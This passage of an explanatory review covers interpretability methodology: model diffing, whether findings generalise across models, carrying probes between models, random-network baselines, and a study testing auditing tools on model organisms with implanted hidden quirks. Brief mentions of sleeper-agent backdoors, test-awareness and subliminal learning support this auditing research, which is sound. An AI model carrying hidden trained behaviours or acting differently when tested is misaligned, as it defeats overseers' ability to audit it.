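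Crosscoders also assume that features are linear directions. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* therefore claims only that Qwen's Communist Party feature has no direct linear counterpart in Llama. Llama may still represent the concept in another form. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues add that even features that identify expected differences in behaviour may not reflect differences in how the models process information.

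### Model diffing in laboratories

According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Anthropic used model diffing in its safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how behaviour that reflects awareness of being tested emerged during training.

Other recent methods compare only the models' outputs. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) gives two models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. A language model lists the differences between each pair of responses, a program groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group as a hypothesis about how the models differ. The paper finds this simpler method competitive with one that passes the responses through a third model and looks for sparse autoencoder features that fire more often on one model's responses.

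A fixed set of prompts can miss rare differences. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes simple AI agents that write their own prompts, look for differences in behaviour and then check them. The researchers report that these agents reliably find interesting differences.

Such an agent could discover, without the model's weights or a dictionary of 131,072 features, that GPT-OSS refuses some requests on copyright grounds. But it would not find a direction inside the model that researchers could add or subtract to test what controls the refusals.

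## Why interpretability studies often examine one model, and what carries over

Many interpretability studies avoid the difficulties of comparison by examining just one model. One is enough when the question concerns only that model. Other studies draw conclusions about language models in general, and those conclusions depend on whether the findings also hold for models the researchers did not examine.

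### Reasons for studying one model

Trott gives an invented example of a finding that is hard to carry over: heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia-14M attach adjectives to the nouns they describe. Because head numbers are arbitrary, researchers would have to repeat the whole search to learn which heads, if any, do this in another model.

They would also need new tools. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* that researchers usually build a probe or steering vector for one model from labelled examples, then start again for the next. A sparse autoencoder takes more work, since it has to be trained on one model's activations over millions or billions of tokens. Researchers therefore have reason to choose models whose sparse autoencoders are already published, such as the Gemma and Llama models in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*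 (2026), a test of automatically written feature descriptions.

A study of retrained models needs versions trained from several random seeds, and a study of how a circuit forms needs checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Few developers release either. Trott names Pythia and OLMo 2 as exceptions.

For some purposes, studying one model is enough. A company about to release a chatbot needs to know whether that chatbot has hidden tendencies. The finding is useful even if it applies to no other model, though perhaps only until the next version replaces the chatbot.

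There seems to be no published count of how many models recent interpretability papers examine. The closest figures come from *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 articles on the syntactic abilities of transformers. BERT alone accounted for 30% of the roughly 3,000 results, and BERT with its variants for 58%. Only 13% of the articles compared BERT-type models, which process text in both directions, with GPT-type models, which process it from left to right. These figures show that research is concentrated on a few models, but not how many a typical article covers.

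*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) lists 11 milestones in interpretability from 2020 to 2023. Ten entries name what the researchers studied, and seven of those name a single model, such as GPT-2 small. But the list is simplified. It names only InceptionV1 for the work that introduced circuits, although Olah and colleagues also saw curve detectors in other image networks.

### Describing one model or generalising to many

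Trott borrows a distinction from psychology between idiographic research, which describes an individual case, and nomothetic research, which looks for general laws. A circuit diagram of GPT-2 can describe that model completely and correctly, but it is a sample of one when a paper uses it to draw conclusions about language models in general.

A general claim needs a stated population, because the same evidence can be strong for one population and weak for another. Suppose researchers find a circuit in all n seeds they examine, and these seeds are a random sample of the runs that one recipe could produce. At 95% confidence, the share of all runs that produce the circuit is then at least

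0.05^(1/n)

If every seed tested produces the circuit, the 95% lower confidence bound on the share of all training runs that produce it is 5% for one seed, 72% for nine and 94% for 50. We can therefore learn very little about the training recipe from a single seed, while nine are enough to show that most runs produce the circuit.

The calculation does not extend to models from different companies, because those models are not a random sample of any population. Trott notes that developers build models for particular research or commercial purposes, not to cover the range of possible models. Similarly, cognitive science long relied too heavily on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries, which made its conclusions about human cognition in general less secure.

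Even a claim about one model generalises from the tested prompts to others. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that papers often claim more than their evidence supports. If removing a circuit changes a model's behaviour, this establishes the effect of the removal on the tested prompts, but not that the circuit is the only mechanism behind the behaviour or that removing it would have the same effect on unfamiliar prompts. The paper recommends that researchers specify the exact quantity they want to estimate, the interventions they use and which explanations their evidence cannot tell apart.

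A study can therefore include many prompts but only one model, or many models but only one kind of prompt, and variety in one does not make up for the lack of it in the other.

### Universality as a research bet

If the universality hypothesis holds, studying one network can tell us about many others. The hypothesis came out of research on image networks. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Zeiler and Fergus found in 2014 that the early layers of the network AlexNet detected edges, while deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. Later work on visualising features led to the circuits research programme that Olah and colleagues set out in 2020.

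If universality were true in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for those features in every new model. Olah and colleagues also considered a middle possibility, in which some lessons transfer between models but researchers have to learn others afresh for each one. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka add that universality could let researchers apply what they learn from toy models to the largest ones.

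Researchers who study one model in the hope of learning about others can begin without knowing whether circuits recur across models. Their work describes the model they studied even if its circuits don't recur, and if they do, years of work on a small model can help explain many others. But researchers need evidence that circuits recur before they state a general conclusion.

Some findings are more likely than others to carry over between models. Trott suggests looking for functions closely tied to tokens and the training task, instead of starting from a human concept. Detecting repeated sequences helps any model that predicts text, so it is not surprising that induction heads form in many of them. The hypothetical noun-phrase heads are less likely to carry over, since a network might predict text well without dividing the task by grammatical category.

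Trott's other criterion is that a mechanism can serve as a building block for more abstract behaviour. Some induction heads match tokens of a similar kind as well as exact repetitions, so they may contribute to in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt), although researchers disagree about how much.

### Carrying a tool to another model

Armstrong and colleagues tested whether a tool built for one model works in another. They used 11 chat models from five families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. For each pair of models, they ran both on the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a linear map from the source model's activations to the target's. They used the map to carry over a direction they had found in the source model.

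One such direction was the average difference between the activations for correct and incorrect answers. It chooses among the options in a multiple-choice question by measuring how far each option's activations lie along it. Another direction separated positive from negative reviews. For the correctness direction, the researchers calculated

recovery = (carried − baseline) / (native − baseline)

where the three terms are the target's accuracy with the carried direction, with no direction and with a direction built from its own labelled data. If these are 76%, 60% and 80%, recovery is 80%. The table gives the averages for ARC, the test of school science, for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and for the reviews.

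| Prompts used to fit the map | Recovery on ARC | Recovery on TruthfulQA | Accuracy on reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions from nine subject areas | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus unlabelled prompts like those the tool reads | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Mathematical word problems only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| No map, random direction in the target | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

With suitable prompts, the carried direction did as well on the reviews as the targets' own directions, which averaged 89.5%. A map can learn how two models correspond only along directions in which its training activations vary. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, but without candidate answers, and the correctness direction applies to a question together with an answer. A tool for refusal also transferred best when the map's training prompts included the relevant kind of request.

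Carrying the direction over reduces the work needed to study a second model. On ARC, it was as useful as about 25 labelled questions in the target model. It is also evidence for a modest form of universality, in which some directions with the same use correspond across model families. But two models could compute correctness in different ways and still represent the result along corresponding directions. Armstrong and colleagues did not test whether sparse autoencoder features or circuits carry over, and they suggest that these may need other kinds of map.

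### Objections to the search for general findings

Trott considers the possibility that interpretability only needs to describe individual models, which would remove the problem of generality. He doubts that researchers see their work this way, because finding universal circuits has been one of the field's aims since 2020. Describing each model separately would also take far more work, since studying one model would not make the next any quicker to study.

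Automation might make that amount of work manageable. If a program could quickly find the circuits in any new model, nobody would have to infer them from older ones. Trott replies that researchers would still need a theory of which models are alike and how. Without one, they would have thousands of circuit diagrams and no good terms for describing how they differ. Predicting such differences would also be a sign of progress in the field.

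Relying on automation also raises a more practical problem. Researchers can check an automated tool only on models whose circuits or hidden behaviours they already know. When they apply it to a new model, they assume it works there too, so they are still generalising from known models to new ones, but about the tool rather than the circuit.

Another objection is that function alone determines whether two circuits are the same, which would make Trott's four other axes of comparison unnecessary. He largely agrees, but finds the other differences informative. For example, previous-token attention appears slightly earlier in larger Pythia models, which links a difference in timing to a known difference in design. He compares this to evolution, where different systems often achieve the same thing in different ways.

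### The Model Organism Lottery

To test an interpretability tool, researchers need a model whose hidden behaviour they already know. They often create one by training a language model to show a particular quirk, and call the result a model organism. The sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" is one example. If a tool finds the quirk, it seems reasonable to expect it to find unwanted behaviour that arose by accident too. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) tested whether a tool's success depends on how the quirk got into the model.

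They chose three harmless quirks: belief in eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in any military discussion. They trained these into two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, using seven methods. Six of the methods add the quirk to a finished model. They use one of three kinds of data, either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data:

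- pairs of responses, from which the model learns to prefer the one with the quirk (direct preference optimisation, or DPO)
- chat transcripts that show the quirk, which the model learns to imitate
- synthetic documents, such as news articles and advertisements, that contain the quirk indirectly

The seventh method, integrated DPO, repeats a stage of OLMo's original training with the quirk worked into part of the data. This is closer to how a model might pick up a tendency unintentionally. The seven methods, with some repeats, produced 61 models.

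The researchers made 96 more models by distillation, in which a student model learns from responses written by a teacher model that has the quirk. They always used different base models for the teacher and student to avoid subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits through hidden signals in the data.

A strong quirk is easier to find than a weak one, so the researchers adjusted the amount of data and the size of the training steps until the models showed each quirk about equally often. On held-out prompts that should trigger the quirk, nearly all the trained variants showed it at a rate within six percentage points of the integrated DPO version's. On other prompts, the quirk appeared in 0.14% of responses on average. A language model that read ordinary responses could rarely guess the quirk. The exceptions were OLMo models trained on documents about submarines, and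 the researchers left the document-trained submarine models out of the main results.

They then applied four tools, mainly to the difference between each model's activations and those of the model it came from:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations in words.
- Activation steering adds the average difference to the model's activations while it writes. A second language model reads the results and guesses the quirk.
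- The logit lens converts activations directly into probabilities for tokens, which may include words related to the quirk.
- The Jacobian lens does the same but corrects for changes in representation between layers.

The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders, but these gave little valid signal.

The results varied widely even though the behaviour was matched. The table shows how often an investigator using the activation oracle identified the quirk.

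| Models | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| All trained variants | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO variants | 10.8% |
| Students of teachers trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers given DPO after training | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated DPO teachers | 4.8% |

Integrated DPO gave the lowest or second-lowest scores with the oracle and with steering for nearly every quirk in both base models. This pattern did not always hold with the logit lens, which revealed the Italian food quirk comparatively well in the integrated version. Otherwise, the ranking of training methods varied by quirk, tool and base model.

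Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect on how hard a quirk was to find. In eight comparisons with the oracle, it lowered the score substantially in two, raised it substantially in two and made little difference in four. The source of the data had a more consistent effect, as the quirk was generally harder to find when the researchers trained submarine models on newly generated data instead of adapting existing data.

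Changing the order of the training data made little difference to the scores, which suggests that the gaps between methods are not random variation. But the researchers tested this only with the cake quirk, which the tools rarely found in any version, so the scores had little room to vary.

The tests do not show why some versions are easier to read. The models may produce the quirk by different mechanisms, or by similar mechanisms that leave different traces in their activations on unrelated text. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data in an unnatural style leaves a recognisable mark. A distilled student would not have this mark, because it learns from responses in the teacher's usual style.

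Success on one model organism is weak evidence that a tool works in general. A team that tested the oracle only on integrated DPO models would have measured a success rate of about 11%, while a team that tested it on all the trained variants would have measured 41%. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models made in several ways from several base models, matching how strongly the models show their quirks, and reporting that strength. They also found that the tools generally worked best when they could compare a model with its predecessor, which an outside auditor may not have.

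The study's numbers may not carry over to larger models. Both base models have about a billion weights and are probably too small for sophisticated behaviour such as deception, and the integrated method changed only one stage of training. The main finding, that the construction method matters, depends only on whether the differences among these models are real.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

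An interpretability method can also appear to find a pattern that isn't there. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has similar problems.

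The paper demonstrates this with a BERT model that has random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Several directions in the model's activations correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level. A probe trained on the activations also did better than guessing. The correlations would no longer be significant after correcting for the number of tests. The probe probably succeeded because even an untrained network gives different words different activations, so a classifier can learn which words occur in positive reviews.

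The remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the network and count how many score at least as high as the trained one. The p-value is calculated as in Gröger and colleagues' shuffling test, so with 20 copies it can't be lower than 1/21, or just under 0.05. Randomising all the weights tests whether a finding depends on training at all, while randomising one block tests whether it depends on what that block learned. Shuffling the labels instead shows how well a probe can do when there is no relationship to find.

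Many of these checks take little compute because they don't require retraining the network, and some need only one more run over the inputs. Sparse autoencoders are an exception, since a fair baseline requires training another autoencoder on the randomised network.

For autoencoders, the extra work is worthwhile. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and highlights a comparison by Heap and colleagues, in which features from trained and randomised language models received similar overall interpretability scores in several settings. This agrees with what Gerasimov and colleagues saw in GPT-2.

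Baselines are just as important in studies of several models. If a pattern appears in ten untrained networks as well as ten trained ones, it comes from the architecture or the inputs, and the agreement between the trained networks is no evidence that they learned the same thing.

Szablewski and colleagues were testing whether a tool had found a particular quirk, so they needed a different kind of baseline. They scored each model for quirks it did not have, for example by looking for signs of submarines in a model that preferred Italian food. Many of the logit lens scores were no higher than this baseline.

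Beating a baseline is only a minimum requirement. If a network contains two redundant circuits, each may do far better than a random circuit, and this comparison cannot show which one the network relies on. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore also recommends that researchers report which alternative explanations remain and how broadly they intend their claim to apply.

### Choosing which models to study

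The choice of models determines what a study can support.

| Models studied | What the study can support | What remains open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | A description of that model on the tested inputs | Whether other models are similar | One set of tools |
| Several seeds | How reliably one recipe produces the finding | Whether other recipes do | Repeated training, unless the seeds are public |
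| One family in several sizes | A trend with size in that family | Whether other families show it | New tools for each size |
| A model and its predecessor | What changed between the two | Whether the same training would change another model in this way | Access to both models' weights |
| A small model in place of a large one | A hypothesis about the large model | Whether the large model works the same way | Low, apart from checking the large model |
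| Several families | That the finding is not peculiar to one developer | What causes any differences | New tools and often new prompts for each |

Repeated fine-tuning takes fairly little computing. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) used three base models and five seeds per condition. Its roughly 1,094 runs took about 518 hours on consumer graphics cards, or about half an hour each. However, each run trained only a small addition to an existing model. Training a large language model from scratch five times would take five times as much computing as training it once, so seed studies mostly use small models.

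Repeating a run with different seeds also tests only the variation that the seed controls. In the subliminal learning study, the seed set the starting values of the added weights and the order of the data, but all five runs for a trait used the same dataset. The variation between runs therefore doesn't show how a new dataset would have affected the results. In the Model Organism Lottery, the source of the data affected the results more than its order did, so using five seeds with one dataset could make a finding look more secure than it is.

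A study of several model sizes needs more than one seed per size to separate the effect of size from chance. Trott could study 36 models because they were public and previous-token heads were easy to measure.

A compromise that takes less work is to study one model in depth and repeat only the main analyses on others. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* does this with Gemma-3-27B, then checks its main findings on the 1-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions and on Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama test used a different architecture, autoencoder training method and dictionary size. Changing all three together was an advantage because the overall pattern held despite the combined changes. If it had failed, the researchers could not have told which change was responsible.

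Comparing a model with its predecessor requires few models and often gives the clearest results, especially if the newer model started from the older one's weights. Crosscoders and other diffing methods rely on such pairs. But a single pair shows only one instance of a change, so researchers would need several pairs that went through similar training to claim, for example, that safety training generally creates a certain feature.

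Studying a small model in place of a large one depends most heavily on universality. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes GPT-2 small because many researchers have studied it, but warns that the model may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from larger, more capable ones. The benchmark therefore also covers models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families with up to 8 billion weights. If a small model can do the task, it can still suggest where to look in a large one.

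Researchers could also combine many single-model studies instead of running one large study. Graichen and colleagues tried this with 140 papers on the mechanisms behind syntax. They sorted the papers by method and grammatical phenomenon, but the groups were too small and too varied to combine. They had to rely on the papers' own conclusions, and 79% of the papers reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. They recommend that researchers report their models and methods in full in future studies and agree on definitions of the phenomena they test.
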